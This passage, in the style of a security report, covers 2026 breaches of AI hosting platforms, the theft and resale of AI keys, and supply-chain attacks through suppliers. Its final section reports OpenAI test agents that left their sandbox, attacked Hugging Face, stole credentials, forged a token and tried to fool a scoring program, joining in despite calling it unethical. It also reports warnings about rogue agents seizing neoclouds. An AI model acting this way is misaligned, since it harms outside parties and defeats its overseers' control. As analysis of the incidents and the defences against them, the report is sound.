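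OpenCode and CommandCode have also blamed distillation. Financiarul's *Clienții Railway trebuie să revoce și să înlocuiască cheile de acces* (2026) reports OpenCode's announcement that a "large scale distillation attack" had affected 1.4% of the users of its Console service. These companies may be right, since copying a model takes a very large number of answers, and anyone doing it has an obvious reason to avoid paying for them. But distillation remains only a plausible motive without evidence from the buyers' side, because billing records show which model answered and how much text it produced, not what the buyer did with the text.

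Railway also says that the attacker used "abliterated" AI models, which have had their safety restrictions removed, and tools similar to a hacking framework called ARTEX. It credits Wiz for the comparison to ARTEX, and iTnews notes that Railway did not publish the evidence. The attacker tried many routes at once, which fits automated agents but doesn't show which models they ran on.

### Zeabur's two breaches

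Zeabur, a Taiwanese platform, began as a student project by its founder, Yuanlin Lin. Cybernews reports that the company lists only seven employees. On 27 August 2026 an attacker exploited a flaw in NextChat, a chat application that a customer was running on Zeabur's shared machines, and from there reached the company's own production systems. The attacker used customers' keys for services such as OpenAI and Anthropic at the customers' expense, according to the OECD's *Zeabur Cloud Platform Breach Exposes AI Service API Keys, Causes User Losses* (2026).

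A few days later, a seller on the dark web offered 612 gigabytes of what they claimed was Zeabur's complete data, including source code and cloud management keys. According to SETN's *Zeabur資安風暴延燒！暗網驚見612GB「完整資料」打包開賣* (2026), Lin replied that the attackers had mainly targeted environment variables and that he had no evidence that all customer data had leaked. Ray Wang, an AI expert quoted in the same article, suspected that the attackers might have the customer database. Zeabur closed the route, replaced internal passwords and keys, and made three large changes to its security design within two weeks.

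An attacker nevertheless got in again on 14 October, using administrators' credentials that Zeabur had stored unencrypted. Joseph Perry, a security researcher quoted by Cybernews, pointed out that some of the administrators' tokens had been active since January 2024, had no expiry date and had survived the clean-up after the August breach. Zeabur says the attackers may have taken the credentials in August but has not confirmed it. If so, Zeabur replaced many credentials after that breach but missed the stolen ones. Some of its management systems were also open to the public internet, so anyone with such a credential could try it from anywhere.

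This time the attacker could read the platform's main database. The breach exposed 321,810 accounts and 3,218,965 environment-variable records with both names and values, about ten per account. Cybernews reports that almost the same number of users now need a new host, so the breach seems to have affected nearly every user. A much smaller share of Railway's users was affected, possibly in part because its engineers were already working to remove the intruder when the decryption began.

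The attacker also logged in with full administrator rights to 101 dedicated servers belonging to 92 customers. These customers did not share their servers with anyone else, but Zeabur's own credentials still gave the attacker access to anything stored there, including any model weights.

On 19 October Zeabur announced that it would shut down some services on 1 December and close completely by the end of the year. Wiz attributes the closure to the October breach, while Lin said that the company's systems had also become too complex to maintain, which the two breaches had made clearer. Zeabur's seven employees were looking after the secrets of more than 320,000 accounts. Most hosting work can be automated, but someone still has to know where every administrator's credential is and replace it after a break-in.

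### Northflank, Brev and Chainstack

Wiz alerted Northflank, another hosting platform, on 30 October, and Northflank told its customers to treat all their environment variables as compromised. Some customers had already found strangers using their AI keys. menow.fr's *Des clés API d’IA utilisées sans autorisation* reports that Northflank also gave customers with free accounts access to its audit logs so that they could look for signs of misuse. Northflank's investigation was still open on 4 November.

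A customer in this position also has to cancel the old key with the company that issued it, because changing the value stored with the host leaves the old key working. menow.fr's *Railway : vos clés AWS et Google Cloud nécessitent aussi des vérifications* describes further complications, drawn from Railway's customer guides. On Google Cloud, a thief who has already exchanged a key for a temporary token can use that token for up to an hour after the owner disables the key. Any servers, accounts or new keys the thief created also remain, so the owner has to search the cloud provider's logs for them. If the same key is in use on a programmer's laptop or in an automated test, changing it in one place breaks the others.

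Nvidia's Brev gives developers access to virtual machines through SSH keys, credentials for logging in to a remote computer. Nvidia told affected customers that someone might have obtained those keys during unauthorised activity between 4 and 20 October. It replaced the keys and found no evidence of misuse, according to Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys*, but did not explain how the intruder got in or whether they had reached customers' work. This is potentially more serious than the theft of an AI key, which lets a thief use somebody else's model, because an SSH key can give access to the machine on which a developer trains or runs its own.

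Chainstack says the attacker got in through Grafana, a monitoring dashboard that staff had set up in a test system and left open to the internet with its original administrator password, as The Block's *Chainstack says AI-powered security breach exposed customer data; threat now contained* (2026) reports. Behind the dashboard was an internal tool that required no password and had administrator rights over the whole cluster, according to 24-ore.com's *Chainstack zbulon sulm kibernetik me agjentë të inteligjencës artificiale*. The attacker entered on 26 October, reached production systems on 29 October and read stored secrets in bulk on 31 October, when Chainstack detected the intrusion and shut it down.

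Chainstack found no sign that the attacker had exploited a software flaw. Railway's attacker needed a new vulnerability to get in, but after that both attacks relied on credentials and permissions that gave more access than their owners intended. Because the Chainstack attack began with a standard password, better isolation between customers probably would not have prevented all of the October attacks.

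### From stolen key to resale

LLMjacking means using stolen credentials to run AI models on someone else's account, or reselling that access. Read and McCarthy followed two keys that thieves had taken from one of the hacked platforms. The keys had belonged to large organisations and were for Amazon Bedrock, a service through which AWS customers use models from many companies.

Within 30 minutes of the theft, someone at a residential internet address tested the stolen keys of several organisations in the space of one minute. Each test was a single request, sent to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1 and, when that failed, to Claude Opus 5.5, which responded. Over the following days, two of the keys were each used for between 14 and 120 requests a day, with requests on one key coming about a minute apart from those on the other. Wiz concluded that one automated job was checking that both keys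 still worked. A company that pays for thousands of requests a day would be unlikely to notice so few extra ones.

Heavy use of one key began on the fourth day. A program sent one request each to models from several companies, and all of them worked except Fable. A few hours later, a script looked up the account's usage limits, and the bulk traffic started 22 seconds after that. The users made about 800,000 calls in 30 hours, about 90% of them successful, before someone secured the key. They spread the calls across AWS's regions, so each region's usage limits blocked only about 6% of the calls overall. Three-quarters of the successful calls went to Anthropic's Opus models.

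The other key had tighter restrictions. A week after the theft, it appeared in what looked like a resale service. A single address used it to make about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours, more than a million of which succeeded. The same version of the same program had examined both keys beforehand. That connects the two keys, but both came from one platform, so it doesn't show whether the same people attacked the other platforms.

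The delay between testing a stolen key and exploiting it gives the owner time to replace it. Anyone who had replaced either key within three days would have lost almost nothing, even though the thieves had tested it in the first half-hour. Owners can't count on such a delay, because it depends on when a reseller needs more capacity.

Criminals were trading in AI access before October. The security company Pillar Security set up decoy AI services and recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, according to Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*. Three linked groups ran that campaign and searched for AI services left exposed on the internet. Google's threat analysts have since described a similar division of labour, in which one group breaks into companies and another runs what the analysts call LLM Mixers, services that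 pool stolen access from many victims and sell it to subscribers.

One such service, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use of the most advanced models. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* reports that a comparable legitimate subscription costs between $100 and $250. Google believes that Jet Night can make a profit only with stolen keys. One of its suppliers made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. Jet Night would need to sell roughly 16,000 monthly subscriptions to take in that much. The thieves and resellers therefore probably earn far less than their victims lose, but they still profit because they don't pay for the models.

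The number of calls is a poor guide to the damage. Wiz priced the use of its two keys at more than $100,000, or roughly six cents per successful call. In the Jet Night case, a call cost nearly $2. AI companies charge by the amount of text a model reads and writes, so a request from a coding agent that includes a large part of a program costs far more than a short question.

Criminals used to make money from stolen cloud accounts mostly by mining cryptocurrency, as Paige Thompson did. Mining uses up a victim's resources slowly, but a thief with an AI key can send many requests at once to the provider's own chips. Google's Mandiant has investigated cases with charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. In several of its cases, AI services were off in the victim's account until the intruder used a stolen cloud credential to switch them on. A company that has never used AI through its cloud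 account can therefore receive a large bill for it.

### Who pays

The owner of the key is billed first, and whether they get a refund depends on who issued it. After the Railway breach, AWS and Google began giving refunds under their fraud policies. OpenAI and SpaceXAI were reviewing claims one at a time, and Anthropic was still in discussions when Railway published its report. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models with one key, followed its contract, which rules out refunds. It may have little choice, because it presumably has to pay those companies for the same calls.

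Railway has promised to cover any charges the AI providers don't refund. At worst this would cost it about $740,000, or less than $8 for each workspace that the breach may have affected. Zeabur also promised compensation after its August breach and had checked most of the claims by early September. It will have to pay later claims while it closes the business. OpenCode customers reported bills of hundreds to thousands of dollars, though these figures come from individual social media posts.

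When an AI provider refunds a customer for stolen use, the provider takes the loss, because it has already used computing time on the thief's requests, although that time will have cost it less than the list price. Providers that give refunds therefore have more reason to watch for sudden jumps in use and cut off suspicious keys early than providers that refuse them, which are paid even for stolen use. Customers could reasonably ask about a provider's refund policy before they sign up, but few probably do.

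### Many customers' keys in one place

Divided evenly, the $740,000 of stolen use at Railway comes to about $7.40 for each of the 100,000 workspaces. That is too little to justify spending a day breaking into one workspace, especially as the stolen use would resell for less. Breaking into the platform takes much more skill, but the attacker only has to do it once, and can then find the AI keys of every customer within reach with a single database search. The stolen use was certainly spread unevenly, because many workspaces will have held no AI key and a few large customers may account for much of the total, but an attacker doesn't need to know in advance which customers those are.

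Breaching a hosting platform saves a thief much of the effort of searching public code for keys. A scan of 7.25 million public code repositories on Gitee, a Chinese service, found 26,400 working keys that programmers had published by mistake, according to The Hacker News' *26,400 Valid Cloud and AI Credentials Found Exposed in Public Gitee Repositories* (2026). That is about one for every 275 repositories. Zeabur's database alone contained more than 3.2 million environment-variable records. Many were probably harmless settings, such as a language or time zone, but developers also store keys in environment variables on purpose, and those keys are much more likely to be current than ones published by mistake.

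Infosecurity Magazine's *Cloud Vulnerabilities Surge Fourfold in Less Than a Year* (2026) reports a study by Datadog, a monitoring company, that found nearly half of the organisations using Google's Gemini models rely on long-lived API keys. If keys expired within an hour, the resellers who waited four and seven days to use Wiz's two keys would have found them expired.

Keeping keys with a platform has advantages, though they depend on the platform. Railway had engineers on duty around the clock and a working alert, which few of its customers could have afforded on their own, and it could negotiate refunds for all of them together. A developer who keeps keys on a private server is a less attractive target but may take much longer to notice a theft. Zeabur's customers took on the same risk of a mass theft as Railway's but got much weaker protection.

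For a developer with its own models, the most valuable stored variable may be a key to the storage that holds the models' weights. Railway's attacker mostly searched for the names of AI providers' keys, which are easy to sell. A thief who wanted models could search the same way for the names of storage keys.

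## How a breach passes from one supplier to the next

Many of the keys the Railway attacker could reach gave access to accounts at other companies, including AI providers and GitHub. Security specialists call this weakness *transitive trust*. If company A lets company B into its systems, and B lets company C into its own, anyone who breaks into C may be able to reach A, even though A has no contract with C and may never have heard of it.

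An intruder who moves from one company to another starts with only the access that the second company granted the first. If company A lets company B read one folder, an intruder at B can read only that folder at A. But if an employee of A once saved a password in the folder, the intruder can use it to reach systems that A never meant B to reach. A list of official permissions leaves out passwords stored this way, so it is hard to work out in advance how far a break-in can spread.

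The risk also grows with the number of suppliers. If each supplier has a 2% chance of a serious break-in each year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one break-in among *n* suppliers is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 33% for 20 suppliers. If each of the 20 has ten suppliers of its own, *n* is 220 and the chance is nearly 99%. The actual danger to any one company is much lower, because most of those break-ins would never reach it. The risks also aren't independent, since many companies use the same suppliers and one break-in can harm them all on the same day.

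### Cloud Hopper

Spies were exploiting transitive trust before AI hosting platforms existed. Between 2016 and 2018, investigators exposed a campaign against managed service providers by a Chinese group that security firms call APT10. Managed service providers run other companies' computers, so their administrators can log in to many clients' networks.

PwC and BAE Systems described the method in *Operation Cloud Hopper* (2017). The group sent malicious emails to a provider's staff, took over administrators' accounts and used the provider's normal connections to enter the networks of the clients it wanted. It then moved the stolen files back onto the provider's network and sent them out from there. A client watching its traffic would have seen data going to the company that managed its systems.

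In December 2018 US prosecutors charged Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, two men they accused of working with China's Ministry of State Security. According to the indictment, their group had been attacking service providers since at least 2014 and had reached the providers' clients in at least 12 countries. Reuters reported in 2019 that the providers included Hewlett Packard Enterprise and IBM.

The clients were paying the providers for work that required logging in, so they could not shut them out. But they could have insisted on administrator accounts that worked only during an agreed job and only on the machines it concerned. These limits slow the response when something breaks at night, which is one reason providers prefer permanent access.

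### The first breach at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI is a hosting platform with more than 10,000 customers. It runs open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, and fine-tunes them by training them further on a customer's own data. Its co-founder Lin Qiao says in Observer's *Lin Qiao’s Fireworks AI Bets on Specialized Models Over General A.I. Hype* (2026) that some customers fine-tune their models every few hours. A customer that retrains this often can't easily approve each data transfer by hand, so it has good reason to give Fireworks a key that allows ongoing access to its data.

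Fireworks detected an intruder on 6 October 2026, told affected customers between 7 and 9 October and published a bulletin on the 9th. The intruder had used internal credentials to read environment variables from evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs. Cybernews' *Uber data breach exposes thousands of drivers’ licenses* reports that the credentials belonged to an employee. Fireworks said the intrusion affected a limited number of accounts and that it had found no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, personal information or requests. This was weak reassurance, because a company has often examined only part of its records three days after finding an intruder.

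On 9 November Fireworks reported that the first breach had also affected billing details and, for some customers, datasets and models. It discovered this with help from Unit 42, the investigations team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that the investigators blamed a well-known criminal group. Fireworks thinks the motive was LLMjacking.

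Fireworks has since replaced credentials, removed administrator rights that staff and programs did not need, and made it harder to create new credentials without permission. It may have made the last change because it worried that the intruder would create their own keys, as the European Commission's intruders did, but it has not said that the intruder did so.

### The second breach, through Fireworks' own provider

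Fireworks rented its research and development machines from an outside cloud provider, which reports of the bulletin do not name. That provider had a security incident on 23 October. The next day an intruder used it to reach Fireworks' machines and run a program there, which exposed more customer data. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breach included tens of thousands of files, some containing customers' data (Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026).

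Fireworks says it detected the activity the same day and that neither breach affected the service that runs models for customers. Detection was much faster than at Microsoft or Sakura Internet, but an attacker can still copy many files in a day.

The company had been responding to the first breach for more than two weeks by then. Replacing its own employees' credentials could not have prevented an attack that came through its provider. The timing does not prove that the same people carried out both attacks. Fireworks linked the criminal group to the early October breach but, according to Claims Journal, gave no information about who carried out the later one.

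### Whose models, and how complete

Unlike Railway and Zeabur, Fireworks has acknowledged that intruders reached customers' models, but press accounts differ on what the intruders got. Cybernews refers to "model weights" without saying which breach exposed them, while Inc. Russia lists weights in its account of the second breach. Both omit a qualification in Fireworks' own text.

The updated bulletin, as quoted in TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*, says that for a limited set of accounts Fireworks had discovered "impact to secrets, datasets, and incomplete models". Bloomberg's account uses almost the same words and says the discovery came during the investigation of the first breach. ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach* also mentions "incomplete model weights". Fireworks described the result of the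 second breach only as "additional customer data impact", which could include weights but doesn't mention them. The intruder probably reached parts or unfinished versions of some customers' models in early October. It is unclear whether the second breach exposed any more.

Fireworks' word "incomplete" could describe very different losses. Developers usually store a large model as several files, and a thief who lacks some of them may have nothing that runs. Training software also saves copies of a model at intervals, and a copy from halfway through training will run, but less well than the finished model. The loss could also be an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that many developers produce when they fine-tune a model. An adapter does nothing by itself, but a thief can download the public model it belongs to and combine the two. "Impact" could mean either that the intruder copied the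 files or only that the intruder had access to them.

Fireworks has not named the owners. TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* says that Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, used Fireworks to train models as well as run them, but Cursor's published list of losses does not include a model. Uber and Notion have not reported losing one either.

Since Fireworks works with open-weight models, the stolen parts probably came from customised versions of public models. A thief could have downloaded most of such a model legally. The owner paid for the fine-tuning, which someone who has the dataset can repeat. Lin told Observer in July that data gives a company a lasting advantage "because it cannot be copied". She was talking about competitors, who cannot easily collect the same data, but an intruder can copy the files.

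### Uber's storage

Uber's loss began with credentials that Fireworks held. Uber told Iowa's attorney general that the intruder used a service provider's credentials to enter a cloud storage environment that Uber had set up for the provider's work. Uber's own security team oversaw the environment. The files were images of driver's licences and text extracted from them, including names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers.

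This may explain why Fireworks' first bulletin said the company had found no evidence of access to datasets or personal information. If it had checked only its own systems, it would not have found Uber's files, which were stored elsewhere. A supplier investigating a break-in also has to check what the stolen keys open on other systems, and often only the customer has the records that show this.

Uber had alerts switched on, but none went off, because the credentials were valid and the data moved along a route Uber had approved. A rule like the one that detected Storm-0558 at the State Department might have flagged an unusual number of files or activity at an odd hour, though theft is hard to distinguish from normal activity when a supplier processes files in large batches.

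ITPro reports that Uber's investigation dated the attack to 7 October, the day after Fireworks detected the intruder, and that Uber heard from its supplier on the 9th. If both companies have their dates right, the intruder took the licences after Fireworks knew about the intruder. Fireworks might have prevented the theft by immediately warning every customer whose keys it held. But that would also have alarmed thousands of customers, most of whom had lost nothing, and Fireworks may not have known on the first day which keys the intruder had read.

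Estimates of the number of drivers affected have grown. Whittaker's *Uber confirms hackers stole thousands of drivers' license information in data breach* gave figures for three states totaling 7,870. ITPro counted at least 16,236 from a larger set of state filings that still lacked totals for California, New York and Illinois. Inc. Russia reports that Uber is notifying almost 150,000.

The stolen credentials did not give access to any of Uber's other systems, so Uber had limited which systems its supplier could reach. It had been less strict about how much data the supplier could see within those limits. The extracted text suggests that Fireworks's job was to read each licence once. If so, Uber could have removed each image when Fireworks had finished with it.

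### Notion's transcripts

Notion, which makes software for shared documents and notes, lost data held by Fireworks. It used Fireworks to sort conversations with its AI assistant by type for Insights, a feature that shows administrators how their staff use AI. The intruders got transcripts of users' messages and the assistant's answers.

Infobae's *Notion confirmó que conversaciones con su asistente de IA quedaron expuestas* (2026) reports that Fireworks took six days after first alerting Notion to confirm that customers' transcripts were involved. On 2 November Fireworks told Notion that attackers had accessed a small set of data, which at first looked like artificial test data. Notion disconnected from Fireworks the next day and deleted everything it had there. Fireworks said on 6 November that customers' data might be involved, and confirmed on the 8th that the transcripts were. Notion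 began contacting customers on the 9th, more than two weeks after the second breach, which was the source of Notion's loss according to UA.News' *Fireworks AI cyberattack exposed Notion customer chats*.

Notion says that Fireworks had promised in its contract not to keep the data. Fireworks says that its service for running models keeps nothing by default. Neither statement explains why the transcripts were there to steal. If UA.News is right about the route, they could be reached from machines that staff used for development. Fireworks engineers may have copied them to test software, though this is only a guess. Engineers often want real examples for testing, and such copies can easily fall outside the rules that apply to the main service. A promise to delete data does little to protect a customer that can't check whether the promise was kept.

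The leak affected less than 1% of Notion's workspaces, and most of the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them or where. Notion had evidently taken the sensible precaution of removing the labels or never sending them, but it could not do the same for names and secrets inside the text. On 11 November it cancelled keys to its own service that it had found in users' messages, and the next day it warned other companies whose keys appeared there, according to Thomas in *Notion AI*.

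Notion could therefore recognise at least some keys, automatically or by hand, once it searched for them. A similar search before it sent the transcripts to Fireworks would have let it remove those keys with little effect on the feature, which only required information about what people were using the assistant for.

### From Cursor's storage to developers' computers

Cursor had also given Fireworks a read-only access key to a storage area that Cursor used to share data with the company. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* describes how an intruder went from this read-only access to publishing software under another company's name.

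The storage held records of users' coding sessions with Cursor's AI agents, mostly from 2025. These users had not turned on Privacy Mode, a setting that keeps their data out of training. Cursor says the records concerned less than 0.05% of its users. Some records contained working credentials, which the intruder used to enter outside services that Cursor's own staff relied on. It is not clear why users' sessions contained credentials for these services, but perhaps some of the users were Cursor employees, who presumably write code with their own product.

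In those services the intruder found old source code, some customer support messages and passwords that users had sent to the support team. Midnight Blizzard had found similar secrets in Microsoft's email. Cursor detected the activity through its monitoring, cancelled the Fireworks key, replaced the exposed credentials and shut down some internal services. It acted too late to protect one credential, which could publish extensions (small programs that add features to the editor) on Cursor's marketplace.

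On 29 October the intruder used it to put altered copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, where Cursor's users would receive them as normal updates. They stayed there for about 11 hours, from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*. The copies collected details about each computer and tried to install an SSH key that would let the attacker log in later. Anthropic's official extension was unaffected.

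Up to 5,000 developers received an altered copy. Cursor said that an important step would have failed on most machines because it needed administrator rights, and TecnoAndroid reported that programming errors stopped the backdoor from working on many Windows and Mac computers. A better-written version could have given the attacker access to the computers of thousands of programmers, who tend to have keys to their employers' systems.

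Cursor had followed standard advice and made the key read-only, which kept the intruder from altering or deleting anything in the shared storage but did not protect the credentials in the files. Anyone deciding what a supplier may read has to consider what the contents would let it do. In Cursor's case, removing passwords from the old records, or deleting records no longer needed for training, would have stopped the intruder at the first step.

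Cursor's notice of 30 October covered the altered extension. On 13 November, Cursor published a fuller account that included the key held by Fireworks. Reports of that account do not say which of the two breaches exposed the key, but the first is more likely because Fireworks had already said that the intruder read stored secrets.

### Vercel and an employee's AI tool

In April 2026, attackers broke into Vercel, an American company that hosts websites and web applications. The breach started with a supplier, a small AI company called Context.ai, whose tool one Vercel employee used. Such tools often ask for permission to act in the user's Google account so they can read documents or email, and then hold a token for that account.

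In its bulletin of 19 April, Vercel traced the intrusion to a break-in at Context.ai. The intruder took over a Vercel employee's Google account, used it to get into some of Vercel's internal systems, and read environment variables that customers had not marked as "sensitive". Vercel stored the sensitive ones in a form that nobody could read back, and it found no evidence that the intruder had obtained them. Customers had to turn on this protection themselves, as they did with Snowflake's second proof of identity.

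The effects of the Context.ai breach spread through one employee's account to Vercel, then to AI Stats and its customers. AI Stats, a Vercel customer that runs a gateway to AI models, replaced its internal secrets after reading the bulletin. By 21 April it had found no sign of access to its users' data, but its *Security Notice* (2026) still recommended that all its customers change their API keys.

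Vercel could have stopped the breach from spreading this way by requiring an administrator to approve any outside tool before it connected to a work account. Staff dislike such rules because they want to try new AI tools immediately, and a company that builds software for AI developers may be especially reluctant to stop them.

### Qubole's forgotten permissions

Qubole processes large datasets for other companies, partly for machine learning. It works inside its customers' AWS accounts, so each customer creates a *role*, a set of permissions that someone else can temporarily take on. The role's trust policy lists who may use it. When Qubole needs access, it asks AWS for the role, and AWS checks the policy and issues short-lived credentials.

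This is safer than sending Qubole a permanent key, because Qubole then holds no key to the customer's account that a thief could steal. But AWS can only check that the request comes from Qubole's account. In October 2026 an attacker took control of two user identities in that account and could then request any role that trusted them. Playtech's *Hackerii au furat date de la zeci de companii* reports that the campaign lasted from 14 to 26 October and affected dozens of companies.

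Some of the customers had stopped using the roles but never deleted them, so AWS still honoured their permissions. Like Microsoft's signing key from 2016, an unused role causes no errors and costs nothing to keep, and the employee who created it may have left years ago.

The attacker collected passwords and keys from the customers' accounts, including keys for AWS, Microsoft's Entra ID and Okta, a login service, and used a program to test which ones worked. Sentra, a data security company, observed the attacker gathering about 100 passwords and keys in seven minutes. The attacker then downloaded whatever stored files each role could reach, without selecting particular ones. One customer lost millions of files. An AI developer that had given Qubole access to the storage holding its weights could have lost them the same way, even though the attacker wasn't looking for models.

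Sentra noticed suspicious activity at some of its own clients and told Wiz, which investigated with Mandiant. How the attacker got into Qubole's account is not public, and Qubole had made no announcement when the news appeared. AWS said on 11 November that the problem had not affected its services, according to AndreyEx's *Хакеры используют доверенный доступ к AWS для взлома нескольких облачных сред*. AWS also pointed out that customers had set up the roles themselves, which is true and is the same division of responsibility it applied to the European Commission. Still, AWS could see which roles had gone unused for a long time, and suspending them after a warning would have protected customers who had forgotten them.

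Customers who still need a supplier can limit each role to the files it needs and accept requests only from the supplier's known network addresses. The address restriction would have stopped an attacker who used Qubole's credentials from elsewhere, but not one working from inside Qubole's network.

### Where each chain could have stopped

The chains below run from the intruder's first known point of entry to the people at the far end.

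| Case | Chain | Link to cut | Who could have cut it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Hopper | Service provider → clients' networks | Permanent administrator access | Provider or client |
| Uber | Fireworks → Uber's shared storage → drivers' licences | Access to so many licences at once | Uber |
| Notion | Fireworks' cloud provider → Fireworks' development machines → Notion's transcripts | Real conversations within reach of development machines | Fireworks |
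| Cursor | Fireworks → Cursor's shared storage → internal tools → marketplace → developers | Working credentials in old session records | Cursor |
| Vercel | Context.ai → employee's Google account → Vercel → AI Stats and other customers | An outside tool's access to a work account | Vercel |
| Qubole | Qubole's AWS account → customers' roles → stored files and further keys | Roles that nobody used | Each customer |

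Deleting an unused role takes minutes, but removing every password from years of session records is harder because secret-scanning software misses some. Narrowing what a training platform can read may slow the work a developer uses it for. A dangerous permission is also easier to identify after an attack than to find among hundreds of others beforehand.

Notion had the least control over its chain. It could have sent Fireworks less data, but it could not inspect the development machines or choose the company that hosted them. A developer that fine-tunes a model on such a platform has the same problem, because its weights may pass through machines owned by a provider it did not choose. The developer can ask the platform which upstream providers it uses and which of them can reach customers' models, but the answer may be out of date within months because platforms move to wherever they can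 find chips.

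## AI agents that break into hosting platforms

People chose the targets in all the cases above, even where AI did part of the work. In July 2026, however, AI agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model takes actions, such as running commands or opening web pages, and uses the results to decide what to do next. OpenAI was testing how well agents running on two of its models could exploit software flaws, with some of the models' usual safeguards switched off. The agents left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which had no part in running the test.

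### Hugging Face, 11–13 July 2026

Hugging Face processes the datasets users upload so that visitors can browse them on its website. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the break-in began when a malicious dataset ran code on a machine doing this processing. Wiz had gained access in much the same way in 2024, using a model file.

From there the agents collected credentials, some of them from the cloud's metadata service, as in Wiz's test. They spread into several internal clusters over a weekend. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, says they went from one dataset-processing program to administrator access in several clusters in under 13 hours.

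In its first notice, on 16 July, Hugging Face said the intruder had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. OpenAI later reported that the agents had run code on 41 of the programs that process datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and taken credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, internal network and staff messaging system. They also used Hugging Face's signing material to forge a token, then used the token to download a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. As with Microsoft's stolen signing key, other users' files, including private models, may also have been accessible. OpenAI did not list any model weights among what the agents took.

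Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models, datasets or Spaces, and verified that its published software packages were clean. Many developers install those packages, so an altered one could have spread as the fake Claude Code extension did. One agent changed code in a private repository, but the change never reached a release. Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a company may have lost data even if it finds no large export in the logs it has reviewed.

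*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 700 agents took part in the attack, mostly looking for clues to how OpenAI's scoring program worked so that they could fool it and cheat on their test. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them tasks with no solution. In their recorded reasoning, agents described the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined in anyway. The three investigators, who work for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, took no payment from OpenAI, but the company could remove confidential details from their report.

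### Tracing the attack to OpenAI

Hugging Face detected the intrusion early the following week. It uses AI to sort alerts from its monitoring tools, and this system connected several signals that staff might have dismissed individually. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach an engineer within minutes on any day, which suggests the weekend had slowed its response.

The log recorded more than 17,000 actions by the agents. Hugging Face first tried to analyse it with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator's attack data from an attacker's. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. Running the model on its own machines also kept the stolen credentials in the log from going to another company.

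The analysis showed what the agents had done but not whose they were. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity in its research systems led OpenAI to investigate its agents. The next day it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company, and contacted Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and had found the address of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. OpenAI publicly took responsibility on 21 July, ten days after the agents broke in.

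OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. On 27 June its staff traced suspicious network activity to agents in the same kind of test and decided not to stop it. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over one of OpenAI's internal systems. The staff made repairs, and the hacking tests resumed two days later.

In ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?*, Joshua Saxe, a former AI security lead at Meta, says that several AI organisations had already experienced similar incidents and that the industry had not taken basic precautions. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* agrees that known methods would have prevented this incident, but argues that more capable agents will require better methods, which will be available only if people invest in them now.

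### Modal's open sandbox

The agents ran part of their attack from Modal, a cloud platform that runs developers' code in sandboxes (isolated environments for code that might be harmful). A Modal customer had set up an interface that let anyone on the internet run code in its sandbox. Claims Journal reports that, according to Hugging Face, the agents used a sandbox at an outside provider as the base for the whole campaign. They also used stolen credentials to connect the sandbox to Hugging Face's internal network.

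Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said the agents had not compromised the platform itself. OpenAI quotes Modal's assurance that its isolation held, and describes an agent that gained full control inside the customer's container but went no further into Modal. There is no independent check of this, though neither company's account contradicts it.

For Modal this was an account breach, and its other customers were apparently safe. But isolation between tenants doesn't protect an outside company from attacks by one tenant's machine. The thieves in Operation Aurora likewise moved Google's code through computers at Rackspace. A provider can look for customers' interfaces that require no password and warn the owners, but it can't block them all, because many customers rent servers to offer something to the public.

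### Sutskever's warning about neoclouds

In September 2026, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the AI companies OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, predicted a worse kind of attack. Asianet Newsable quotes him as writing, "Next time agents successfully go rogue, they’ll try taking over a neocloud". He expected the agents to use the neocloud's chips to run more copies of themselves, and urged neoclouds to greatly strengthen their security.

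The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's own chips, which made them fairly easy to stop. Within days, OpenAI had shut down the internal research model that had done most of the hacking. It could not have shut down a copy running on stolen chips. More copies could also attack more targets at once, and the Hugging Face attack had already shown how much several hundred agents could do in a weekend.

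The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of such agents could take over the whole internet with a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers), according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. Most of those computers have too little memory to run a large model, so agents that needed more copies of such a model would get more from one data centre full of AI chips.

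AI agents would first need a model to run on the hosting platform. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up a terabyte, nearly all the GPU memory of a server with eight 141-gigabyte chips. The agents would have to steal their own weights or use a public model that might be less capable. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, says agents have already broken out of their environments and into other people's, but that a full escape is still hypothetical. Using a public model is closer to reality. Jack Clark describes in his newsletter a prototype virus, built by researchers, that runs a public model on the GPUs of infected machines to work out how to infect more.

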